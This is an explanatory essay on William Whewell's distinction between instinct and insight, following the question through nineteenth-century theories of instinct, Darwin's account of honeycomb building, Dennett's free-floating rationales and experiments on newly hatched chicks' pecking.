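# Instinct and insight: whether behaviour that looks guided by understanding needs ideas behind it, in animals and machines

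## What is the difference between instinct and insight?

In *History of Scientific Ideas* (1858), the English polymath William Whewell distinguished instinct from insight as two ways in which a creature's actions can fit the world around it. A creature that acts by instinct behaves as if it took account of distance, force or the differences between things, but it cannot think about them. A creature that acts by insight has those relations in mind when it acts, and can also reason about them when there is no action to take. The contrast raises the question of whether behaviour that looks guided by understanding must have any understanding behind it. This question has since come up in experiments on animals, in the philosophy of mind and in research on artificial neural networks, mostly without reference to Whewell.

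His first example is a lamb, which follows its mother almost as soon as it is born, over ground it has never walked on. Because the ground is uneven and the wind pushes the lamb, its leg muscles have to contract a little differently at each step to keep it from falling. To work out those contractions, an engineer would need geometry for the slope and mechanics for the wind and the weight. The lamb knows no geometry or mechanics and has had no time to practise, yet its legs do roughly what the engineer would calculate. If the lamb has no grasp of space and force, it is hard to see what makes its movements correct.

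### What Whewell meant by an idea

Whewell (1794–1866) was Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and an ordained priest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* credits him with inventing the word "scientist". *William Whewell, Victorian Polymath* (2024) estimates that he left some ten thousand pages, on subjects from the tides to church architecture. Only two or three of those pages concern instinct. They come at the end of a chapter on how animals move their muscles, in a retitled reissue of the first part of *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, his 1840 work on how science gets its knowledge.

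"Idea" is a technical term in that work. Whewell held that all knowledge has two ingredients. One is sensation: colours, sounds, pressures. The other is whatever the mind adds in order to connect them, and these additions he called Ideas, or Fundamental Ideas. They include space, time, number, cause and resemblance, and a good many more. An observer sees a needle move towards a magnet, for instance, but nobody sees the attraction; the observer infers it, by applying an idea of force. Day follows day in plain view, yet a person who could not count would never know that 365 of them make a year. (Animals, he remarks, are in just this position. They see the sun and moon and cannot reckon by them.)

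According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell thought that the mind supplies these Ideas from its own constitution rather than extracting them from experience. They are undeveloped at first, and it takes experience and effort to develop them. He saw much of the history of science as people getting clearer about ideas they already dimly had. He also held, against Kant, that the Ideas match features the world has independently of any mind. On this view, a ditch really does have a certain width, and a jump can fit it whether or not the jumper has an idea of width.

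(Strictly, force was for him a special form of the idea of cause. In the pages on instinct he lists it as an Idea in its own right, beside space and resemblance.)

He described Ideas in two ways that do not quite agree. In one place he says that they are "Laws of Thought" and not objects of thought, meaning that they are principles by which the mind orders what it senses, whether or not it attends to them. A few pages earlier he says that people can contemplate relations such as space and number apart from the things they connect, and that he calls the relations Ideas when people contemplate them this way. The difference doesn't matter for a geometer, whose perceptions follow the law and who can also think about it. But if a lamb's perceptions follow the law and the lamb cannot think about it, the lamb has Ideas only in the first sense.

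### From the reflex to the plucked grape

Whewell comes at instinct by way of two easier cases, one on either side of it.

The reflex is the simpler of the two. The pupil of the eye narrows in bright light without its owner noticing, and in many animals a limb pulls back from an irritation even after decapitation. Following the physiologist Johannes Müller, he says that the nerves carry the irritation to the brain or spinal cord, and that it passes straight from there to a muscle. He argues that perception and will play no part and that no Idea regulates the process, because how far the limb jerks, and in which direction, depends only on the limb's own position and condition, not on its surroundings. He calls such movements "blind and involuntary, like the movements of convulsion".

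When someone picks a ripe grape from a bunch, Whewell's sequence is sensation, perception, volition and muscular contraction. Light reaches the eye and produces sensations of round, purple and green, which the mind connects by means of Ideas into the perception of a partly ripe bunch of grapes over there. An act of will follows, and only then do the muscles contract. Whewell thinks ideas are needed between sensation and action because the sight of the grape does not determine how the hand will move in the way that a blow to a machine determines how the machine will move. The hand may go round an obstacle or push it aside and still reach the same grape. Sensation and action are connected here, he says, "not by physical but by intellectual ties".

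The mental part of the process can also fade gradually. People walk, talk and eat hardly aware that they are directing their muscles, and a walker lost in thought keeps his balance using sensations in his feet that he barely notices. Whewell finds this very curious but leaves most of it to psychology.

He found instinct "extremely difficult to refer to either" extreme. It seems to need no thought, like the reflex, but it also fits the surroundings and changes with them, like the picking of the grape. His other main example is a hunting dog, which chases certain kinds of animals and ignores the rest, so its behaviour follows resemblances and differences. It crosses and recrosses a field until it finds the scent, which is a sensible way to search an area. When it leaps, it matches its effort to the distance and the height. He says such actions are "such as if they were determined by Ideas".

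The dog is better evidence than the lamb, though. Whewell keeps Ideas out of the reflex because the movement depends only on the state of the limb. But on rough ground the state of the limb depends on the ground, because a foot that lands early, on a rise, leaves the leg more bent than a foot that lands late, in a dip. A set of reflexes, each responding to the bend and load of its own leg, might take a lamb a fair way across a field without anything that could be called an idea of space. The dog's leap is harder to explain this way, because the dog has to set its effort before it leaves the ground, when it is still some distance from the fence and its legs have not yet met anything that could correct them.

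### Four marks of instinct

Whewell gives no list of criteria. His examples and remarks yield four, but the list is a reconstruction and the numbering is not his.

The first mark is that the action adjusts to relations and not only to a stimulus. The lamb moves its muscles differently depending on the shape of the ground and the force of the wind, and the dog adjusts its leap to the size of the gap. A fixed pairing of one stimulus with one movement would not produce this variation.

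The second is that the creature needs no practice, and this troubles Whewell most. He compares the lamb with a child, who learns to judge shapes and positions by endlessly handling and looking at things, slowly and laboriously learns to walk, and tells one person from another only after repeated mistakes. He expects this because he holds that Ideas begin as germs and develop through exercise. On his view, a child can't know which muscles will bring its hand to a thing it sees until it has tried. Yet a chick just out of the shell picks up a minute insect, aiming its beak, he says, with the greatest accuracy, and even the human infant sucks almost as soon as it is born. These are common observations from the farmyard and nursery. He cites no experiment for them, and others later tested newly hatched chicks.

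Third, the animal cannot contemplate the principle that impels it or develop it into thought. A dog that jumps ditches all its life never arrives at a theorem about distances. Whewell insists that more schooling would not help, because the ideas that instinct seems to reveal are inadequate for speculation "with whatever labour cultivated". He argues for this less than for anything else in the passage, and he reports no attempt to teach an animal. The claim does agree with a conviction he held on wider grounds. In the preface to *Indications of the Creator* (1846), a selection from his own books reissued with a reply to an early popular theory of evolution, he denies that men grew out of apes and that reason grew out of the conflicting appetites of such creatures. A reader without that conviction could accept everything he says about the lamb and still wonder whether some animals can think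 a little about distance.

The last mark of instinct is narrowness. Whewell wrote that the apparent ideas "only appear to exist so far as such actions are concerned". The dog that measures a ditch well with its legs gives no other sign of being able to measure. Whether that counts against its having an idea is open to dispute. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), held that every species of animal has some correct notions of force, "though excessively narrow" ones. He still counted these as notions, whereas Whewell hesitated to call something an idea if it works only in the act. In the same passage, Peirce credited human beings with an "instinctive insight" that helps them guess the laws of nature, joining the two words that Whewell had opposed.

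The four marks need not occur together. A sheepdog's skill lacks the second mark because it takes several seasons of practice, yet on Whewell's view the dog can no more think about what it does than the lamb can. He has no name for such a case. The infant raises a different problem, because it sucks without instruction but may grow up to study how suction works. The third mark therefore has to describe the principle that drives the sucking, rather than everything the infant will ever be able to do.

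### What insight adds

Whewell uses "insight" to mean the ability to contemplate the relations on which the result of an action depends, not a sudden flash in which the answer to a problem arrives. He mentions mapping in the mind the path one will follow, estimating the force one will exert, and classing the objects one has to deal with. Someone about to cross a stream on stepping stones can run over the route, judge how hard to push off for the widest gap, and sort the steady stones from the slippery ones. She does all this before she moves and could do it even if she never moved. It may be the reason she decides to walk round by the bridge.

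Whewell writes that man possesses Ideas "not only practically, but speculatively". A creature with only practical possession of an idea can act in accordance with a relation, such as distance or force, but cannot think about it. Speculative possession adds the ability to reason about the relation and draw further truths from it. The dog at the stream only gets across, while the woman can also ask whether the straight way across is always the shortest, and so begin to do geometry.

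Whewell asks for more than the ability to contemplate a relation. In his description, man determines his actions *by* the relations that he has present to his mind. An act of insight therefore has to meet two conditions: the agent has the relation in mind and it directs the act, and the agent can also think about it apart from the act. A physicist who catches a ball could write down the equation of its flight, but presumably does not consult it on the way to the catch. Her ability to think about the relation does not show that it guided her hand. A good deal of skilled human behaviour probably meets only the second condition.

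### Does the lamb have ideas or not?

Whewell gives several different answers within two pages to the question of whether animals have Ideas. He first says, without adding "as if", that "sensations moulded by Ideas" govern the lamb's action, and that the dog "practically recognizes" resemblance, space and force. He then says that animals plainly do not have such Ideas in any proper sense, because "ideas imply the possibility of speculative knowledge". In the next article he is willing to grant them, for the sake of argument, "the practical possession of Ideas". By the end he writes about the Ideas that their instinctive actions "disclose", and says that a man cannot conceive how animals possess them.

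Some of this is only loose wording. The denial is qualified by "in any proper sense" and applies to speculative possession, which a dog can lack while still having the practical kind. On this reading, the closing remark means that nobody understands how animals come to have practical possession, which is consistent with the earlier concession. The denial is also less of a discovery about animals than it sounds. If an idea is by definition something that its owner can contemplate, then a creature that cannot contemplate has no ideas, however well it jumps.

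The more serious problem is that Whewell's statements in articles 15, 17 and 22 cannot all be true if "Ideas" means the same thing throughout. In article 15 he says that without Ideas there is no perception of bodies under any aspect. In article 17 he says that when animals act with reference to external objects, they go through the whole sequence of sensation, perception, volition and contraction. It follows that a dog chasing a hare perceives the hare and so has Ideas, but according to article 22 it has none.

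Reading "animals" in article 17 as "human beings" would resolve this difficulty but create another, because he would then have to explain what the dog does when it finds the scent, if it does not perceive anything. The reading does have some support. Physiologists of the period used "animal functions" for sensation and movement, as opposed to nutrition and growth, and his examples at that point are all of people.

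A better way to reconcile the three statements uses Whewell's own two descriptions of an Idea, as a law of thought, which can order sensations unnoticed, and as a relation that someone contemplates. Perception requires Ideas in the first sense, and animals lack them in the second. All three statements can then be true, and practical possession is a real ordering of sensations in the dog that enables it to perceive a hare or a ditch. But this reading requires giving up the phrase "as if". If a law of space gives form to what the dog senses, then an idea did help to determine the leap, though the dog can know nothing about that idea. Whewell never commits himself to this. In his summary of instinct, he writes that it produces actions "regulated by Ideas", then corrects himself in the same sentence to actions that take place as if Ideas regulated them.

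### Representation, thought and consciousness

The more recent term *representation* makes it easier to say what he was hesitating over. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, that can be correct or incorrect, and that the system uses in producing its behaviour. A bruise is an internal effect of a blow, but it isn't a representation, because the body doesn't use it to guide behaviour and it can't be incorrect. Suppose that some pattern of activity in the dog's brain varies with the width of ditches, and that its legs push harder or softer accordingly. If the pattern for a narrow ditch occurs at a wide ditch in the mist, and the dog lands in the water, it makes sense to say that something in the dog was wrong about the ditch. If the lamb gets along by leg reflexes alone, it may fall too, but it is much less clear that anything in it was in error.

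Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the property of being *about* something, which need not involve intending to do anything. The belief that the grapes are ripe is about the grapes, and so is the sentence "the grapes are ripe", but a grape is not about anything. The belief is still about the grapes if it is false, or if somebody has already eaten them. Whewell discusses a related question when he asks how impressions on the nerves can inform anyone of a stone rolling down a hill. He says that people regard these impressions "not for what they are, but for what they tell us", and that they can do so because Ideas connect the impressions into objects. Intentionality is closely related to representation, but the two are different. A sentence in a closed book has intentionality, but it is not an internal state that an animal or machine is using to get across a field.

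Whether the lamb "has ideas" can then mean at least three things:

- whether anything in the lamb represents the slope of the ground;
- whether the lamb can think about slopes when it is not walking on one;
- whether the lamb is conscious of the slope.

Someone who answers no to the first question takes Whewell's "as if" in its strongest sense, in which the movements fit the slope but nothing inside the animal stands for it. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second gives practical possession a definite meaning, namely that the lamb has a state that is about the slope and steers its legs, but can do nothing else with that state. The later notion of tacit knowledge is related. Answering yes to the second probably means answering yes to the first, since a creature that thinks about slopes while lying in a barn needs something to stand in for the absent slope. Whewell's argument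 mainly concerns the second question. He is confident that the answer is no, and from there he moves towards answering no to the first, which does not follow.

Consciousness is a separate matter, as Whewell's own examples help to show. The walker in a reverie stays upright by sensations he hardly notices, so sensations can guide behaviour even when awareness has almost gone. A lamb, meanwhile, might feel the wind keenly and be unable to think about force. Whewell did not doubt that animals feel. Early in the chapter he describes the nerves as carrying sensations inwards to become objects of "the animal's consciousness", and he allows animals will as well. But he would not grant that they have Ideas, or at least not steadily.

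None of the three answers would explain how the lamb came to be built so that its movements suit the ground. Whewell doesn't explain this in his pages on instinct, though other writers of his century offered several explanations, from design by a creator to natural selection.

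## If the animal has no ideas, what fits its actions to their ends?

Nineteenth-century writers gave five main answers. Darwin's does without the idea that the animal seems to lack, and the other four differ in where they put it. Paley and Brougham put it in the mind of God, Cuvier in a picture the animal is born with, Lewes and Butler in the animal's ancestors, and Hartmann in a purpose the animal is not conscious of.

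Most of them were asking a slightly different question from Whewell's. He wondered how a creature could act on distance and force without having ideas of them. They were more struck that an animal could work towards an end it knew nothing about, such as food for young it would never see. A bee might not know what a cell is for and still have some grasp of how wide it is, but the arguments often shift between these two kinds of ignorance.

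All five answers also assume that the animal has not simply learned what to do. But according to Groos's *The Play of Animals* (1898), the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace argued for some time that birds build nests by imitation and memory, and only later accepted that they inherit part of the skill.

### In God

The clergyman William Paley, in *Natural Theology* (1802), defined an instinct as "a propensity, prior to experience, and independent of instruction". One of his examples is the butterfly that lays her eggs on cabbage, which her caterpillars can eat but she can't. Her parents died before she hatched, so nobody taught her to do this. To work it out alone, she would have to remember being a caterpillar and conclude that the little round things dropping from her body would turn into caterpillars too, and every butterfly of her kind would have to do the same. Paley thought it obvious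 that no butterfly reasons like this. Since the choice of plant still suits the caterpillars, he credited it to God.

Some of Paley's contemporaries had a simpler theory, that a hen sits on her eggs because they feel cool and smooth against her overheated belly. Paley doubted it, but his better reply was that it would not matter if it were true, because the hen would still get hot just when there are eggs that need the heat. If a gardener lights his stoves exactly when his fruit needs forcing, nobody puts it down to luck. The reply is strong, because finding the mechanism does leave its timing unexplained. It also means that God need only design the hen once. After that, she can sit on her eggs because it relieves her heat, with no idea of a chick.

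Henry Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, wanted God more closely involved. His *Dialogues on Instinct* are conversations with his political ally Lord Althorp, set in 1837. Their main example is a solitary wasp that digs a hole, lays an egg, and stocks the hole with just enough grubs to feed the larva, which will hatch when she is dead. Brougham says she works "without knowledge, and in the dark". Althorp suggests that the Creator gave her an appetite for carrying grubs, which is satisfied when she has carried the right number. Brougham answers that this appetite would have to be absurdly particular. She would have to enjoy bringing the eleventh grub as much as the first, take no pleasure in a twelfth, and want them all in this hole, not a hair's breadth to one side.

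Brougham also rejects the comparison of the bee to a mother who eats because she is hungry and so makes milk without intending to. The mother only eats, and her body makes the milk, whereas the bee makes every wall and angle of the cell by her own movements. If the work shows design and the bee has none, someone must be supplying the design while she works. Brougham reads Newton as holding that God acts directly in the movements of animals, and he agrees.

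Althorp's best objection comes last. Flies lay eggs on the stapelia, a plant that smells of rotting flesh, and the maggots starve. If God guides each fly, then the mistake is God's. Brougham replies that a faulty general law would be just as unworthy of God as a mistake in a particular case, and that further knowledge would probably explain the fault away. At most, this shows that Althorp's view faces the same problem. It doesn't explain why the fly makes this mistake and not some other. A fly that goes by smell should go wrong exactly where something else smells like meat, as it does with the stapelia.

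(Nor does the wasp's ignorance of her larva show that she is in the dark about the hole. She has to find it again every time she comes back with a grub.)

### In a picture the animal is born with

The French anatomist Georges Cuvier thought that permanent inborn images or sensations in an animal's brain make it act just as ordinary sensations would. He compared the bee to a sleepwalker, pursuing a kind of dream from which it never wakes. Johannes Müller, the physiologist whom Whewell followed on the reflex, took up the comparison. Richards (1982), in *The Emergence of Evolutionary Biology of Behaviour in the Early Nineteenth Century*, notes that before Cuvier, the German philosopher Hermann Samuel Reimarus had proposed that an inborn "idea or image" guides animals. According to Rasmussen, in *Invertebrate Psychology before and after Darwin*, the English entomologists William Kirby and William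 Spence believed that a bee is born with geometrical figures impressed on its brain.

The sleepwalker is a good comparison for what Whewell called instinct, because he has the skill and very little else. He may get down a dark staircase without stumbling and yet be unable to answer a simple question about it. Cuvier's image would also count as a representation. On this view the bee does have something like an idea inside her, though she can use it only to build.

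But a bee could have a picture of a hexagon and still not be able to make one. Brougham asks whether it would be any less wonderful for the bee to make a large hexagon if she had a small ready-made one to copy. The human sleepwalker has an advantage over the bee, because he learned the stairs while he was awake.

A fixed picture in the bee's dream also explains too little of what she builds. Kirby and Spence themselves reported, as Rasmussen recounts, that perhaps one cell in ten is irregular, and they took these cells to be adjustments to circumstances. If the dream changes whenever the bee meets an obstacle, she must be perceiving the obstacle, and it is hard to say what the dream contributes.

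### In the animal's ancestors

The English philosopher George Henry Lewes called instinct "lapsed intelligence". On this account, animals long ago used thought to do what their descendants now do by instinct. Repetition turned the acts into habits, and the descendants inherited the habits without the thought. The novelist Samuel Butler took a similar view further in *Unconscious Memory* (1880, reissued in 1910). He held that offspring are the same person as their parents, continuing to live, and that they unknowingly remember what they did "when in the persons of their forefathers". On his view, a chick pecks well at its first attempt because it has, in a sense, pecked millions of times before.

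This does fit the way skills work. A practised pianist no longer attends to her fingers, and may play worse if she tries. Charles Darwin, in *The Origin of Species* (1859), agreed that habit accurately conveys an animal's frame of mind when it acts by instinct. He retold an experiment by the Swiss naturalist Pierre Huber on a caterpillar that builds a complicated hammock in stages. Huber took a caterpillar that had finished the sixth stage and put it into a hammock finished only to the third. It rebuilt the fourth, fifth and sixth stages. He then moved a caterpillar from a hammock at the third stage to one finished to the sixth. Most of its work was already done, but it seemed unable to benefit and tried to go on from the third stage, where it had left off. Darwin compares it to someone interrupted in a song, who has to go back before continuing.

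Darwin had once believed something like Lewes's theory. Gordillo-García, in *The challenge of instinctive behaviour and Darwin's theory of evolution* (2016), traces this belief in the notebooks Darwin kept before he read Malthus on population in 1838, and shows that he never entirely gave up the idea that habits can be inherited. But Darwin saw that inherited habit could not explain the best examples of instinct. The worker bees that build the comb are sterile, so a worker that found a better way to build could not pass it on to offspring, and the queen and drones, which do reproduce, build nothing.

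Biologists later doubted that animals inherit acquired habits. The zoologist Ray Lankester had praised an early version of the memory theory in an essay. When he reprinted it in 1890, he added what the introduction to the 1910 edition of Butler calls an apology for having advocated the theory. Even if animals did inherit habits, some ancestor would have had to start each one, and the first wasp to store grubs on purpose would have needed the same foresight that Paley found incredible in a butterfly.

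### In an unconscious purpose

The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann attributed the foresight back to the living animal, but as unconscious foresight. In his chapter on instinct, which Butler translated, he defines instinct as acting for a purpose without being conscious of the purpose. He first argues that the body can't explain instinct. The hare has the same digging equipment as the rabbit, but only the rabbit burrows. Spiders with the same spinning organs make quite different webs, and one kind makes none.

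Hartmann argued mainly against the theory that an animal contains a fixed mechanism. He said that the end stays constant while the means vary. When François Huber, Pierre's father, prevented bees from building downwards as they usually do, they built upwards, and then sideways. The outermost cells, which touch the hive, have five sides instead of six. Birds sit on their eggs to keep them warm, but small exotic birds in a heated aviary hardly sit on theirs. Hartmann thought that a mechanism would need a separate part for each of these variations, like a piano with a new string for every note. He found it inconceivable that a mechanism could make a bird sit on its eggs whenever the temperature fell below a certain point.

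Hartmann was right that instincts vary with circumstances, but he underestimated what a mechanism can do. A thermostat handles both frost and a mild evening without a separate part for each, by comparing the temperature with a setting and switching the heater on or off. Because a mechanism can vary its action in this way, Hartmann's argument for an unconscious purpose is much weaker. He also doesn't explain how this purpose would lead an animal to the right means. Even Butler, who thought the chapter worth translating, rejected Hartmann's Unconscious, which by the end of the book has become a sort of person that rules and creates everything.

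### How bees could build hexagons without knowing what a hexagon is

Darwin knew that the honeycomb was the hardest case to explain without any idea behind it. He expected many readers to think it would overthrow his whole theory.

By the estimate Darwin used, a hive consumes twelve to fifteen pounds of sugar to make a pound of wax. Bees therefore save sugar if they build cells with as little wall as possible for a given area of opening. If the cells are identical regular polygons with no gaps between them, they must be triangles, squares or hexagons, because no other regular polygon has corners that fit exactly round a point. A regular polygon with *n* sides and an area of 1 has a perimeter of 2√(*n* tan(180°/*n*)), which gives the following lengths.

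| Shape of cell | One side | Perimeter | Wall needed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1.52 | 4.56 | 2.28 |
| Square | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Hexagon | 0.62 | 3.72 | 1.86 |

The last column is half the perimeter, since two cells share every wall. Hexagons need about 7 per cent less wall than squares and 18 per cent less than triangles. A circle has a still shorter perimeter, but circles touch only at points and can't share walls, so each would need its full perimeter of 3.54. In 1999 the American mathematician Thomas Hales proved that no division of a plane into equal areas, with straight or curved walls, uses less wall than the hexagons.

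A comb has two layers of cells, back to back, and each cell ends in a shallow pyramid made of three rhombs. According to Brougham, the astronomer Maraldi measured the angles of these rhombs as 109°28′ and 70°32′. A young mathematician called Koenig then calculated which angles would save the most wax, and his answer differed from Maraldi's measurements by two minutes of arc. Brougham redid the calculation and found that Koenig had made a mistake and that the bees' angles were the best for this shape, though he admits that his own check on real comb was not very close. In 1964 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth described a different shape of cell bottom that would save very slightly more wax.

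Darwin thought that a few simple habits would produce all of this. He began by comparing living species in order, from humble-bees, which make separate, irregular, rounded cells, to the hive-bee, which makes perfect prisms. A Mexican bee, *Melipona*, falls between them. Its honey cells are nearly spherical and so close together that complete spheres would overlap. Wherever two would overlap, the bee builds a flat wall between them.

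The walls are flat because the points where two equal spheres meet are equally far from both centres, and so lie on a plane halfway between them. A cell with six evenly spaced neighbours in its own layer therefore has six flat sides, and three more neighbours in the layer behind give it a bottom made of three rhombs. Darwin asked William Miller, a Cambridge professor, to check the geometry, and Miller confirmed that if the centres are no more than √2 times the radius apart (about 1.41 radii), the planes between the spheres form the hexagonal prisms and rhombs of the hive-bee's cells. At that limit the spheres just reach the farthest corners of the cell bottoms, and if they were further apart the corners would stay full of wax.

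So the bee can make a hexagonal cell without aiming at one. She only has to hollow out a round space, stand at the right distance from her neighbours while they do the same, and stop before she breaks through.

Darwin tested this by putting a thick strip of wax between two combs. The bees dug small round pits in it and widened them into shallow basins. Where several bees worked near each other, the rims met when each basin was about as wide as an ordinary cell and its depth was about a sixth of the diameter of the sphere it formed part of. The bees then stopped digging and built flat walls along the lines where the basins met. A basin of that depth is about 0.75 of the sphere's diameter across, so the centres must have been about 0.75 of a diameter apart. That is close to Miller's limit of 0.71, given that the measurements were made by eye on a curved surface.

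Next Darwin put into the hive a narrow ridge of wax, coloured with vermilion and so thin that basins as deep as before, dug from both sides, would have broken into one another. The bees stopped in time, and left thin flat plates of red wax roughly where the theory predicted. Darwin supposed that they could feel the wax getting thin, because it bends. In another test he painted a little vermilion wax on the edges of a few cells, and soon found tiny specks of the colour throughout the new walls all round. Many bees had worked on each cell, with none in charge.

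The account can also explain Hartmann's five-sided cells. A cell at the edge of the comb has two neighbours beside it, two beyond it and the flat wall of the hive, so the bee has five surfaces to stop at. The same habits it follows in the middle of the comb can therefore produce a pentagon at the edge.

Later work supports Darwin on the local rules but suggests that bees adjust more than the simplest version of his account implies. François Huber had already reported that when he put glass, which bees dislike building on, in the path of a growing comb, they turned the comb aside before reaching it. In *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?* (2018), Vincent Gallo and Lars Chittka reopened the question of whether such behaviour involves planning. Michael Smith, Nils Napp and Kirstin Petersen, in *Imperfect comb construction reveals the architectural abilities of honeybees* (2021),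 used image analysis to study places in natural comb where workers have to pass from small cells to large ones or join two combs begun separately. Perfect hexagons can't fill such gaps. The bees used cells of intermediate size, repeated combinations of irregular shapes, and gradual changes of tilt, and they began some of these changes before they reached the gap. Their joins were about as good as those of a mathematical model that took the whole gap into account, although each bee could sense only what was near her.

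Golnar Gharooni-Fard and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by printing foundations with cells of the wrong size. Depending on how far the size was off, the bees merged cells, tilted them, or built a new layer over the printed pattern.

Some of this may be planning. But a bee that makes each cell slightly larger than the last when she senses open space ahead would also appear to anticipate the join, even if nothing in her represented the finished comb. These studies do rule out the idea that bees build one shape regardless of circumstances, a view Darwin never quite held either. He had watched bees, where two pieces of comb met at an angle, pull down the same cell and rebuild it in several ways, sometimes returning to a shape they had first rejected.

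Karl Marx, in *Capital* (1867), wrote that a bee puts many an architect to shame, but that even the worst architect differs from the best of bees because he "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality". This is close to what Whewell meant by insight, since the architect can draw a building that nobody will ever put up. No experiment on comb has shown a bee doing anything like that. But Marx's choice of the architect favours his argument. Most people on a building site do not have the whole plan in mind, and a mason who cuts his stone to a template may be nearer to the bee. The mason's template still came from someone who had the plan, though, and the hive has no such planner.

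### Reasons that nobody had

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett generalised Darwin's answer. Hexagons save wax, which is a good reason for bees to build them. This was true long before any mathematician worked it out, and it affected how bees evolved, because colonies that wasted less wax had more honey left for the winter. Dennett calls such a reason a *free-floating rationale*. It explains why the animals are as they are, but neither they nor anyone else had to represent it. Paley was right that there is good reasoning behind the butterfly's choice of a cabbage, but wrong to suppose that somebody must have gone through it.

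Dennett's name for what the animal has is *competence without comprehension*. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) he puts a termite mound beside Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, which it resembles to a surprising degree. Gaudí had drawings, and reasons that he could explain. The termites have neither, and no termite is in command. Selection needs only that some variants do better than others and pass on what made the difference. (The training of a neural network, which keeps the changes that improve its score, is a relative of this process.)

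Selection also explains the mistakes that were a problem for Brougham. It will preserve a fly that lays her eggs wherever it smells of rotting meat, so long as the smell usually comes from meat, even though she loses the maggots that hatch on a stapelia.

But Dennett's argument answers the question about ends better than it answers Whewell's. It shows that a bee can build hexagons without knowing why they are useful, but not what goes on in her when she takes up her position on the wax. Darwin says the "greatest difficulty" in his account is that the bee must somehow judge how far to stand from her fellow workers. On his account, the bee doesn't need to understand the geometry of the hexagon, but she still has to judge distance, which is one of the relations Whewell had in mind.

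A bee might dig at the right distance from her neighbour in more than one way. She might measure with her body, digging wherever her legs and feelers reach while she touches her neighbour. Or she might have a state in her brain that stands for the distance, and compare it with the distance she needs. Natural selection explains why either mechanism would spread, but that is no reason to deny that the second contains a representation, since human beings also evolved and some of them understand honeycombs. Both mechanisms would save the same amount of wax, and a naturalist who knew the bees' whole evolutionary history, but had never looked at how they measure, could not tell which mechanism a bee was using.

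## What do experiments on instinct show that the animal knows?

Knowing how a behaviour evolved does not explain how the animal does it, so experimenters have interfered with animals to find out. Some keep a young animal from seeing, or distort what it sees, and check whether it still acts correctly. Others interrupt an adult during a familiar task and watch what it does next. Although the experimenters were testing theories other than Whewell's, the first kind of experiment bears on his belief that instinct needs no practice, and the second on whether the animal keeps track of anything beyond its next movement.

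### Chicks that had never seen anything

Whewell wrote that a chick just out of the shell can aim accurately at an insect, relying on what people had noticed in farmyards. The British naturalist Douglas Spalding tested this in *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (1873, reprinted in 1902). He put hoods on chicks as they hatched, before they had opened their eyes, and left the hoods on for one to three days. Then he removed them, set each chick near small insects and timed what it did.

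The chicks sat still at first, apparently stunned by the light. Within two to fifteen minutes they were pecking at specks and insects, and Spalding wrote that they never missed by more than a hair's breadth. They did not strike at things out of reach. One chick, unhooded at nearly three days old, caught a fly at the first stroke. When he put it on rough ground near a hen, it hopped over small obstacles and ran round large ones, though it had never walked by sight. Spalding thought these results refuted the theory, dating back to the philosopher George Berkeley, that a creature learns to see distance by connecting what it sees with what it touches and how it moves.

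Spalding overstated how accurately chicks peck. The physiologist William Preyer saw them miss by as much as two millimetres, though rarely. A chick must also seize and swallow a speck after hitting it, and Spalding noted that most of his chicks struck five or six times before they swallowed anything. The psychologist Frederick Breed scored striking, seizing and swallowing separately and watched chicks improve over their first days. In 1935 Wendell Cruze tried to find out how much of this improvement came from practice. He kept chicks in the dark for up to five days and fed them by hand. The longer a chick had spent in the dark, the less it missed on its first attempts, so some of the improvement comes with age alone, though practice then brought more.

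The chick also does not know what it is aiming at. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Conwy Lloyd Morgan described chicks that he had hatched in an incubator, so that no hen could teach them. They pecked at almost any small thing within reach and found out by taste what to leave alone. Whewell was roughly right about the chick's aim, but he would have been wrong to say that it knows food by sight.

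### Pecking beside the grain

In 1956 the American psychologist Eckhard Hess asked whether a chick could learn to correct a mistake. He hatched chicks in the dark and fitted them with rubber hoods that held goggles. Some goggles had flat lenses, and others had prisms that shifted everything the chick saw seven degrees to one side. When the eye is three centimetres from a grain, that shift is nearly four millimetres, enough to make the chick miss. Hess used a brass nail set in soft clay as the target, so that every peck left a dent.

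On the first day both groups scattered their pecks, the chicks with flat lenses around the nail and the chicks with prisms around a point to one side of it. A few days later each group's pecks formed a tight cluster, on the nail for the chicks with flat lenses and still to one side for those with prisms. If the chicks with prisms had been learning from their misses, their cluster should have moved toward the nail, but it only shrank. Growing nerves and muscles might explain that without any learning. According to the caption of a photograph of the experiment on Google Arts & Culture, some chicks needed new helmets as they grew, and pecked for a week without getting a single grain.

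Hess took this to mean that a chick can't correct its aim. But a chick that fails constantly for a few days has little chance to learn, because it never gets a grain and so has no successful peck to repeat. In 1968 P. J. Rossi reported in *Science* that newly hatched chicks do adapt to a sideways shift. When he removed the prisms, they missed in the opposite direction. That error is the best evidence that they had learned, because chicks that had only become steadier would have hit the target once the prisms were off.

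Neither result affects Whewell's claim that no amount of labour would develop an instinct into thought. A chick that shifts its aim by a few millimetres has improved at pecking but is no closer to proving a theorem about angles. If Hess had been right, instinct would have been even more fixed than Whewell supposed, because it could not have improved even as a practical skill.

A chick in prism goggles pecks where the grain would be if the light had come straight from it. Whatever the chick uses to aim is wrong about where the grain is, which goes some way towards meeting the definition of a representation. It may be a very modest one, since a fixed link from each place on the retina to a movement of the neck would produce the same misses and would be useful only for pecking.

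### From touch to sight

Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, found that chicks can recognise at first sight objects they have touched, which a link between retina and neck would not explain. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know them by sight if he suddenly gained his vision. John Locke thought not, because the person would first have to see and touch things together. Whewell's child learns shapes this way, by endlessly handling and looking at things.

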